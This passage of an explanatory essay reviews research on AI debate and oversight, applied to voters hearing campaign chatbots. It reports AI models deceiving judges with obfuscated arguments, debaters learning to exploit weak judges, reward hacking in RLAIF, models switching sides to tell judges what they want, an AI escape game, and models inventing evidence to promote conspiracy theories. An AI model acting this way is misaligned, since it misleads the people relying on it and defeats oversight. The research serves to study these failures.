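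With only five pairings, and both conditions failing in the same two, the experiment can't show which condition matters more. Both tasks also have answers that a computer can mark. Results on other material are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

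### Wider gaps in ability

Most of these experiments compare a few fixed pairs of models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the overseen system widens. They used four games. The first two were debate and Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a killer among them. In the third, the overseer had to spot a malicious function that a model had hidden in a program. In the fourth, the overseer tried to stop a model that was playing an AI trying to escape from a company.

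Each model had a general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The team had many pairs of models play each game and gave every model one rating as an overseer and another as the system being overseen. They plotted these ratings against the general ones and used the resulting lines to estimate the result for any gap in general rating between the overseer and the system it oversees.

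By the Elo formula, a model with a general advantage of 400 points would win about 91% of votes against the weaker one. The estimated chance of successful oversight across that gap was 51.7% in debate, compared with 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for the malicious code and 9.4% in the escape game. These estimates assume the overseer can work through a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one, when that improves the odds.

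Debate's lead over the other games is not very impressive, because a debate judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas a player who acts at random almost never wins the other three games. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is therefore barely better than guessing. Success rates generally fell as the overseen system became stronger still, and in debate they settled at around 50%.

In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were neither easier nor harder to judge correctly. Engels and colleagues expected this because any improvement in one debater's arguments is matched by the other's. They saw similar patterns on three of four question sets and mostly flat trends on the fourth. The benefit of more persuasive debaters looks large for AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, small in Kenton and colleagues', and absent here. None of the three experiments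 found that stronger, evenly matched debaters made judges markedly worse. However, this stability depends on both debaters being equally strong and really trying to win. Engels and colleagues warned that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, or might be better at arguing certain views whether or not they are true.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater may not need to be stronger than its opponent to win if it can choose how the argument is structured. In *Debate Update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported on trials with human debaters and judges. They found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. But they found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

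Suppose, for example, that Alice claims 221 is prime. Bob can prove her wrong without finding a divisor. If 221 were prime, dividing $2^{220}$ by it would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 16. Alice responds by splitting the numbers from 2 to 220 into ten ranges and claiming that none of them contains a divisor of 221. At least one of these ten claims must be false, and under the usual rules Bob has to say which. He can find it by trying small numbers until he reaches 13, which divides 221.

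Now suppose the number is the product of two random primes with several hundred digits each. A refined version of the remainder test still shows quickly that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its divisors. Bob and Alice both know that her argument contains a false claim, but neither can tell where it is. Bob has to guess a range, Alice splits that range again, and Bob will almost certainly end up attacking a true claim. In the prime-counting example from the 2018 proposal, Bob could always say which half was wrong, because Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

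Political arguments can have the same structure. The campaign's chatbot might give the voter a forecast of county bankruptcy that rests on forty assumptions about interest rates, building permits and repair costs. An advisor might have good reason to reject the conclusion, such as very different forecasts for similar counties, but be unable to identify the wrong assumption. If it challenges one assumption and the chatbot defends it successfully, the voter may conclude that the whole forecast is sound.

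Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a game in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true and how the truth of one affects the likelihood of the others. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She splits that claim in turn, and they continue until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. At each step, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong.

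Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither player can tell which. Bob can say that the argument fails because exactly one claim is false, and that each claim has a 10% chance of being the false one. Whichever claim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's 90% estimate for it is only 10 points off. If she uses the same trick again at the next step, his error falls to about 1 point. Bob therefore wins by being honest about his uncertainty, and Alice gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

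This protection has a price, which is that some true arguments lose as well. An honest prover is sure to win only if her argument is stable. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest chance that any one of the smaller claims is changed from its true value. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

If eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, overturning two of the eight removes the majority. If the two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a one in four chance of being overturned and the conclusion is certain to fail, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right is more fragile, with $\rho$ equal to 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can be enough to make it fail. The game guarantees the honest prover a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the splitting. With a depth of 3, that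 is 1/256 for the majority of studies and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. The smaller this payoff, the more computation Bob needs to stop a liar from earning as much.

The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim she relies on. Bob's computation stays comparable to Alice's, but it grows exponentially with the number of claims at each split, so Alice can make only a few at a time. The proof fixes Alice's strategy before it builds Bob's winning strategy, which may consult hers at every step of his calculation. The guarantee against liars holds on average over many questions but not for any particular debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found an error in their first version of the main theorem and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

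These assumptions fit an advisor badly, though they may be reasonable for training AI systems, where a company controls both players. A campaign is unlikely to give the advisor access to its chatbot's inner workings, and the chatbot loses nothing when it wrongly accuses the advisor of overconfidence. Advisors can still take one useful rule from the mathematics, which is to be suspicious of a conclusion that needs many uncertain steps to be exactly right, even if each step looks plausible.

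### Training debaters to win

The 2018 proposal rested on the hope that rewarding an AI for winning debates would make it truthful. Anthropic's 2023 training experiment found no strong link between debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports one. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on transcripts of earlier debates, then had it debate copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers trained it to favor the one that left the judge more confident in its side, without telling it which answers were correct. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts.

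During training, the model's expected win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers trained the same model as a consultant, it also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted less, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The researchers then tested the arguments on GPT-4o, a judge neither model had trained against. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (the correlation was 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that training with an opponent taught arguments that work on judges in general, while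 training without one taught some tricks that worked on a particular judge. A campaign that tunes a chatbot on voters' reactions is training it like the consultant, without an opponent. When researchers trained political chatbots purely to persuade, the chatbots became less factually accurate.

The judge got better at telling the two sides apart, but none of this shows that the debater became truthful. It argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, and it learned to defend false answers with more quotations too. To reward truthfulness, developers would have to let the model choose its own answer and then reward it according to the verdict, which makes errors in the verdict more harmful. Approving a wrong answer is the worse error, because it rewards the model for bad reasoning. Elasky and colleagues measured a reduction in wrong approvals, which such training needs, but they did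 not train a model on the verdicts.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) takes that further step. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one AI model grades another's answers during training. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model learns to get high grades without giving good answers. In the debate version, one player proposes a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies, and the judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard RLAIF. They also report that Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, found that accuracy in mathematics improved but that debaters learned to exploit the judge. Training against an opponent therefore seems to make cheating less rewarding but not to eliminate it.

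### A persuader stronger than the citizen

Even with an advisor, a voter remains a weak judge, and the AI systems around her may become far more capable than she is. Debate can still help a judge who is much less capable than the debaters. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight of the puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used, but its judgements improved a great deal when it heard criticism from a model that could solve five in eight. However, the critic was exactly as capable as the AI it was criticising, and the judge could test a proposed rule against the example grids. To help a voter similarly, an advisor would need to be nearly as capable as the persuader and better than the voter at telling true claims from false ones, and she would need some way to check what it tells her.

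Whether she can check the advisor's answer depends mostly on the claim. If the chatbot tells her that Measure 12 raises property tax, the advisor can show her the clause about the fee, and it hardly matters how clever either AI is. If the chatbot tells her that the loan will bankrupt the county by 2045, the advisor must explain a mistake in a calculation, and she may lose track, as the judges did with the logic puzzles. If the forecast is long enough, the advisor's most honest reply might be that the conclusion is probably wrong but that it can't say which assumption is to blame. She can't test that reply, so she can only decide whether to trust the advisor, and a dishonest advisor could say the same about a correct forecast.

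## Citizens as judges

A voter may reject a reply because it contradicts what she already believes, even if she could easily check it. The judges in Khan and colleagues' debates had no reason to care which answer about a science fiction story was right. Two experiments, one about COVID-19 and the other about little-known science, have tested debate on people with prior beliefs.

### Believers and sceptics

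In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited people from both sides of the argument over the pandemic. They surveyed 650 people in the United States about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus, and kept 68 who gave clear, consistent and thorough answers. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

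Each person judged whether claims related to the survey questions were true or false. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking aerosols. Judges gave an answer and a confidence level before hearing any argument. GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, either as two opposing debaters or as one consultant whose side the team had picked at random. Judges could reply or ask questions during the session, which took about 11 minutes. The AI could cite web sources, but judges couldn't read them.

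| Judges in the test by Rahman and colleagues | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy (p < 0.01). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics, so the results give no sign that sceptics learn less from a debate than other people do. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points), but this difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

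The results leave it unclear whether sceptics learn more from a debate than from a single AI. The paper's text gives p = 0.2 for the sceptics' 4.7-point advantage with debate, but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. About 220 sessions of each kind are too few to establish such a small difference with that much certainty. A separate test of whether the two groups responded differently was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

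The consultancy sessions help show how much difference an honest opponent makes. In 140 of them, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges gave up the right answer in about half of these sessions (60% for mainstream judges and 39% for sceptics). When mainstream judges who started with the right answer heard a debate instead, they gave it up 13% of the time. This result is the closest in the debate experiments to the voter's situation, because it compares a deceptive AI on its own with the same AI facing an honest opponent.

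Debate was worse at correcting judges who were confidently wrong. After a debate, 62% of judges who started with a wrong answer and low confidence switched to the right one, compared with only 33% of those who were wrong and at least 70% confident. An advisor might therefore do more to protect voters who are right than to change the minds of those who are sure of something false.

Judges were also too sure of themselves after both procedures. The team measured this with the Brier score,

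$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's confidence in an answer and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Debate left them slightly better off than if they had admitted complete uncertainty every time, and a lone consultant left them much worse off.

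### How strong the convictions were

The two groups of judges were not quite comparable. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and the team then chose 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised. Both groups started with similar accuracy, so the debate judges didn't know more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, which could account for some of debate's 10-point advantage.

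The honest side also had better material. The researchers gave the debaters citations from reliable sources for the true version of each claim and from misinformation for the false version. Reliable sources were plentiful, but finding misinformation often took a special search of untrustworthy sites. A well-funded campaign would not have this shortage. GPT-4o also argued mostly by presenting conflicting evidence. It rarely tried to build rapport, appeal to empathy or tell stories, which a campaign's chatbot might do.

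More importantly, the judges' convictions had little to do with their answers. Before hearing any argument, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and mainstream judges 64.2%. Someone who thinks the virus escaped from a laboratory may have no opinion on whether men produce more antibodies than women, which was another of the claims. The experiment shows that people with opposed views on the pandemic can learn from a debate about a detail of it. It provides much less evidence about what happens when the truth would embarrass their side. The team also tested climate claims, but only AI models judged them.

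### People who know little about the subject

For the second experiment, Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people have strong views on. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only supported research into such flights and then lost interest. The false statement fits the mistaken belief that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants held a false general belief of this kind about their topic.

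The team recruited 507 people online for five versions of the experiment. Most read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued in three turns of up to 100 words each. Others questioned a single consultant.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a consultant, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%), although people became more confident. Debate did help, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 right after it. If all 92 had guessed, there is about a 9% chance that at least 53 would have been right. More than half of the improvement only brought the group up to 50%. Its low starting point may have been partly bad luck, since the other groups started at about 50%.

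Results from another group are somewhat reassuring, because its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% when members answered again after reading a debate but before discussing it with each other. That rise alone is not significant after the team corrects for the number of tests it ran (p = 0.118). The two groups' results together make it likely that debate helped, though probably by less than the 16 points in the main result.

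Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. This would matter to the voter, because a chatbot caught making one false claim about Measure 12 can make another. To test this, they had a third group read a debate about one statement and then answer a question about a different one on the same topic. The group was right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their first question. The test against guessing gives p = 1.0. Because that figure includes a correction for multiple tests, it doesn't prove that nothing carried over, but it provides no evidence that anything did.

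The team argues that this group finished about as accurate as the group tested on the statement it had read about. However, given the margin of error, the difference could be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, so the result is compatible with either full carry-over or none.

### Why 58% and not 88%

Khan and colleagues' judges were right after 88% of debates, so the later results are a large step down.

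| | Khan and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI arguments | 60% | 63% | 41% |
| Right after debate | 88% | 70% | 58% |
| Right after consultancy | 78% | 60% | 49% |
| Debaters' evidence | Verified quotes from a hidden story | Web sources the judge couldn't read | Only what the model already knew |
| Judges | 21 people, trained for a week | 51 people, chosen for careful work in earlier sessions | Untrained people who each judged one debate |

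The evidence available to debaters is probably the main reason accuracy differed between the studies. In 2024, debaters could quote the facts that the judges lacked. In 2026, the debaters had no source text, so when two copies of Claude contradicted each other about aircraft policy, the judge had nothing to check them against. The COVID-19 debates fall between the two in evidence and accuracy. Khan and colleagues likewise found that AI judges did worse when debaters had no verified quotes.

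Other differences could matter too. Khan and colleagues trained and screened their judges, and they let debaters write 50% more in each round. Their older model often conceded when it had the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to a consistent account of the whole topic, to prevent the two sides from drifting into agreement, so their readers faced a more determined liar. No outside experts checked the 100 pairs of statements, and any errors in them would make the judges look less accurate than they were. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

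Confidence was also a worse guide to accuracy in Carro and colleagues' study. People who reported at least 75 on a 100-point confidence scale were right only 74% of the time, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% sure of a verdict.

A voter with the text of Measure 12 has the same kind of evidence as the 2024 judges but no more training than the people in the 2026 experiment. Her chance of judging a claim correctly may be nearer to 88% if the text settles it. But 58% is a better estimate if the claim is about what happened when other counties borrowed money for pipes, and she has two conflicting AI accounts and no source she trusts.

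Testing real citizens is slow and expensive, so both teams also tested whether AI judges given personal beliefs could stand in for people. These judges were poor substitutes for people who hold such beliefs. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics and views on COVID-19 of each human judge. After debates, these imitations were right 78.5% of the time, but they agreed with the person they imitated on only 66% of claims. When Carro and colleagues told models to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

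### Many judges instead of one

An election combines many people's judgements, so it matters whether their mistakes cancel out. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining the answers of people in small groups. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it. When confident people's votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both). These results use the answers of people already in the experiment, so they are not separate evidence that debate works. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate for a few minutes, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

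The gain from voting is roughly what arithmetic predicts. Suppose three judges are each right with probability $p$ and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

Suppose three judges vote independently and each is right with probability $p$. If $p$ is 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time. If $p$ is 40%, the majority is right 35% of the time, and with seven judges this falls to 29%. Majority voting therefore improves accuracy if each judge is right more than half the time, and reduces it if each is right less than half the time.

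This gives a dishonest debater a reason to look for claims on which most people lean the wrong way. Carro and colleagues summarise a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which argues that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Diverse juries might reduce the risk, but a larger jury whose members share a bias would repeat the error. Voudouris and colleagues also want researchers to test debate on the worst claims that a dishonest debater could steer towards. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used fixed statements and so measured only average performance.

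Experiments with AI juries support the warning about shared errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small language models that marked answers as right or wrong. If each of $K$ judges has an error rate $\epsilon$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\bar\rho$, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,[1+(K-1)\bar\rho].$$

The variance of three judges' average error is a third of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated, but 87% of it if the correlation is 0.8. The best models in the test made mostly the same mistakes, and the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. AI judges' errors can also lean in one direction. In 14 of the 20 conditions that Elasky and colleagues examined, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong answers.

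Variety seems to help, at least among AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from discussing a debate, while seven judges drawn from several models and given different personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority were more likely to give up a correct view than an incorrect one, whereas in the mixed panels they were more likely to give up an incorrect view.

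A county electorate is far more varied than seven copies of one model, but a campaign can look for mistakes its voters share. If most people already assume that any county loan raises their taxes, a majority will be inclined to believe the false claim about property tax. Advisors could also create shared errors. If most voters consult the same model and it misreads the fee clause, they will all make the same mistake, and counting more votes won't correct it.

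### Questions with no right answer

All these experiments needed questions with known answers, which limited their topics. Carro and colleagues point out that the topics people hold the strongest beliefs about, such as politically divisive ones, often have no objective answer. On such topics, researchers can measure whether a debate changed people's minds but not whether it improved their judgement.

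An earlier experiment on such questions studied the debaters' beliefs instead of the judges' accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, collected 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and dropped any question on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The models then debated one another on both sides of each remaining question, with a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

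All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for the view they had given beforehand. The researchers then had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its own view and one against. GPT-5 wasn't told which was which, and it usually rated the argument against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and to attack the opponent more, even though they won less often.

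The team suggests that defending a view one doesn't hold takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though it doubts how far the comparison holds. A simpler possibility is that the judge already shared the debaters' views. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually chose the same side of a question whoever argued for it, with about 85% consistency across debates, and the researchers concluded that its prior beliefs probably had a lot of influence. If language models tend to share moral views, a debater defending its own view would often be telling the judge what the judge already thought. The experiment had no human judges, so it can't show whether people would respond the same way.

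### A belief advantage

The team says the result supports the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The result does so only if lying means saying something one doesn't believe, whether or not it is false. The experiment measured a belief advantage, which is how much more persuasive a model is when it argues for its own view. This can differ from a truth advantage even when a question has a right answer.

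Suppose a model's rating is $b$ points higher when it argues for what it believes, and truth makes no other difference. If its beliefs are right on a fraction $a$ of the questions, it gains $b$ points from defending the truth on those questions and loses $b$ points on the rest. Its average truth advantage is roughly

$$ab-(1-a)b=(2a-1)b.$$

If $b$ is 100, a model that is right 80% of the time appears to have a truth advantage of 60 points. A model that is right half the time has none, and one that is right 40% of the time is 20 points more persuasive when arguing for the false side. A belief advantage could therefore explain part of the truth advantage in experiments where the debaters have read the source and usually know the answer. It offers no protection on questions that the models get wrong.

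A question of values may have no right answer for a model's belief to match. If one company's model favours tenants and another's favours landlords, each might argue better for its own side without showing voters the truth. A campaign could choose the model that already agrees with it. An advisor with political leanings would also be more persuasive when defending them, which is a reason to worry about any advisor that argues about values.

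In the 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge. The models often switched sides when the description suggested that the judge would disagree with them, but rarely when they had no description. An advisor that knows a voter's politics might likewise tell her what she wants to hear. The judge also tended to favour the debater that spoke second in each round, regardless of the model or the position. An advisor that always replies to the chatbot would have this advantage even when it was wrong.

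### Facts, forecasts and values

Most ballot measures mix questions that have answers with questions that don't. Suppose the county also votes on a rent-control measure that would limit rent increases to 3% a year in buildings completed before 2010. A voter wants to protect current tenants, but she worries that landlords will sell up and leave fewer homes to rent. Let $p$ be the probability she gives to a serious fall in the number of rental homes, and let $t$ be the highest risk of this that she would accept for the sake of current tenants. She votes yes if

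$$p<t.$$

She starts with $p$ at 30% and $t$ at 40%, so she plans to vote yes. A chatbot working for the landlords can change her vote in several ways. It can raise $p$ to 50% by telling her, falsely, that the limit also covers new buildings, which makes her expect builders to stop building. It can raise $p$ to 50% without misstating any facts, by giving her a pessimistic forecast. Or it can lower $t$ to 20% by persuading her that newcomers looking for a home deserve as much concern as current tenants.

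The measure's text answers the factual question of whether the limit covers new buildings. A debate experiment can score voters' answers against that text and compare them with the answers of people who heard only the chatbot. If debate improved accuracy, this would be good evidence that an advisor could help with the same kind of claim. Other facts are harder to settle. Both sides might quote accurate but different figures for how much local rents have risen, because one counts new leases and the other counts all tenants. The question has a right answer once someone specifies which rents to count, but voters still need a source they trust. For claims like this, the lower accuracy in the COVID-19 debates is a more realistic guide than the 88% accuracy in the debates about hidden stories.

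Voters have to forecast the rent limit's effect on the number of rental homes. Their forecasts can't be checked on election day, and even ten years later nobody will know how many rental homes the county would have had without the limit. Researchers could instead test debate on rent limits that other cities adopted long ago. They would hide the names of the cities, have two AI systems debate what happened next, and ask people for probabilities. Better Brier scores across many cities would show that debate improved people's forecasts on average, but not that they were right about this county. The debaters' training data would also have to exclude the outcomes, which is hard to ensure when models are trained on much of the internet. The debate experiments that measured judges' accuracy all used questions whose answers were already known, so they provide little evidence about forecasts.

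How much risk to accept for the sake of current tenants is a question of values. If 60% of voters side with the tenants after a debate, the result shows which case persuaded them, not which case was correct. Researchers could still usefully check whether voters can explain the other side's best reason, whether their votes fit the priorities they wrote down beforehand, and whether they hold the same view a month later. Even Tarsney's standard of what voters would endorse on reflection can't settle how much risk to accept, because two people could think over all the relevant information and still disagree about how to weigh tenants against newcomers.

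An advisor can therefore correct the claim about new buildings and test the assumptions behind the forecast. When the chatbot argues about what tenants deserve, the advisor can point out considerations that the chatbot left out. If the advisor tries to win that argument, the voter faces a second persuader, and she can't learn from any debate experiment which of the two to believe.

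## One AI persuader and no opponent

A voter usually hears a campaign's chatbot with no opponent to rebut it, like the judge in a consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges made more mistakes as consultants became more persuasive. The voter would still have some protection if the truth advantage held without an opponent, and several large experiments since 2024 provide evidence on whether it does.

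### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The most hopeful result came from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, then GPT-4 argued against the theory and answered their reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that such conversations also reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reported reductions for theories about health.

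The AI in the 2024 experiment argued only for the accurate side. The result shows that a chatbot can move people towards the truth, but not that the truth made it more persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, therefore had AI models argue both for and against conspiracy theories. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. In three of the studies, they instructed the AI to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it was on. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing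 for a falsehood.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o retrained to remove almost all its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when this model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. In the second study, which used the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The rise and fall did not differ significantly in size in either study. The safeguards hardly mattered, because the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the retrained one did. The team measured changes in belief against people's own earlier answers, since it had no control group that went without a persuasive conversation. In earlier experiments of this kind, people who talked to an AI about something unrelated barely changed their beliefs.

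People in the first two studies also liked the misleading AI better. In the first, they rated it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard, compared with 5.14 for the AI that argued against the theory. They found its arguments stronger and its manner less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more. One likely reason is that participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them. But the pattern may not hold for all models. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies and counted only conversations in which the AI argued as instructed, people rated the debunking AI slightly higher.

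True arguments were more likely to change people's beliefs by a large amount. In the first study, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Good evidence may sometimes settle a question in a way that invented evidence can't. But the 100-point scale may explain part of the difference. Belief started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise, and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

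### Stronger persuaders

The fourth study used newer models with their normal safeguards. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people, but the other three models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations.

| Model in the fourth study by Costello and colleagues | Rise in belief when promoting the theory | Fall in belief when debunking it | False claims when promoting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
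| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

These three newer models moved belief by an average of about 20 points in each direction, compared with about 12 for the standard GPT-4o, so they gained about as much persuasiveness for the false side as for the true one. In Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the truth advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. The comparison between the older and newer models is rough, because the fourth study had younger participants and the AI wrote about twice as much per conversation. But it provides no evidence that a truth advantage appears once a lone persuader becomes persuasive enough.

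GPT-5.2, by contrast, promoted a theory in only 21% of conversations when the team told it to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in most of the rest. Belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse. But this protects the voter only if the campaign uses that model, and a campaign that wanted to mislead her could have chosen any of the other three.

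Some people were also much easier to persuade than others. Those who trusted AI more were persuaded more in both directions, while frequent AI users were persuaded less. Political views made no reliable difference. Encouraging voters to trust AI advisors could therefore make them easier for an AI persuader to mislead, unless they learn to trust only the advisors.

### A correction that came from the researchers

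Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then received a correction. The researchers told them in writing that the AI might have used false or invented information, and asked them to confirm they understood that they had probably seen false claims. A new copy of GPT-4o then talked to them and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant initially rated the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o argued for the idea and fell to 10 after the correction.

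An advisor would correct false claims, and these results show that people can abandon a false belief soon after an AI has talked them into it. But the correction had several advantages that an advisor would lack. The researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and participants had good reason to believe the researchers. The correcting AI had the full transcript and the persuader's secret instructions. The persuader could not reply, and the correction reached every misled participant who completed the study. A voter's advisor can tell her that the chatbot is wrong about the property tax, but the chatbot can say the same about the advisor, and there will be no researcher to tell her which one is lying.

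Every misled participant received both the researchers' warning and the rebuttal, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The warning alone might have made people discard what they had heard. To measure the effect of an advisor's arguments alone, researchers would need a group that gets the rebuttal from a second AI without any warning from the researchers that the first one lied.

The correction also left people less sceptical than an honest conversation would have. In the first study, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief, while those the AI misled and then corrected ended 5.8 points below. In the second study, the drops were 12.9 and 3.2 points. The correction may not have fully undone the effect of the misleading conversation. Part of the gap could also be because the correction addressed particular false claims, whereas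 the debunking AI argued against the whole theory.

### Misleading people with mostly true claims

In the third study, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to do the same task using only accurate arguments. Its debunking was about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by only 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 in the second study. An automated fact-check found that 5.9% of its claims for the theory were false, down from 22.8%.

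The 4.55 points are an average of two very different kinds of conversation. In 14.8% of cases, the model didn't argue for the theory. It often started to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. If $x$ is the average rise in the other 85.2%, then roughly

$$0.852\,x-0.148\times 14.4=4.55,$$

which makes $x$ about 7.8 points. This is close to Costello and colleagues' own estimate that the constrained model kept 64% of its misleading effect when it did as it was told. A little under half of the improvement therefore came from the model changing sides, and the rest from weaker arguments. A campaign whose chatbot obeyed the constraint but never changed sides might still mislead people by more than 4.55 points. It might not manage the full 7.8, because the model probably changed sides on the theories that were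 hardest to defend truthfully.

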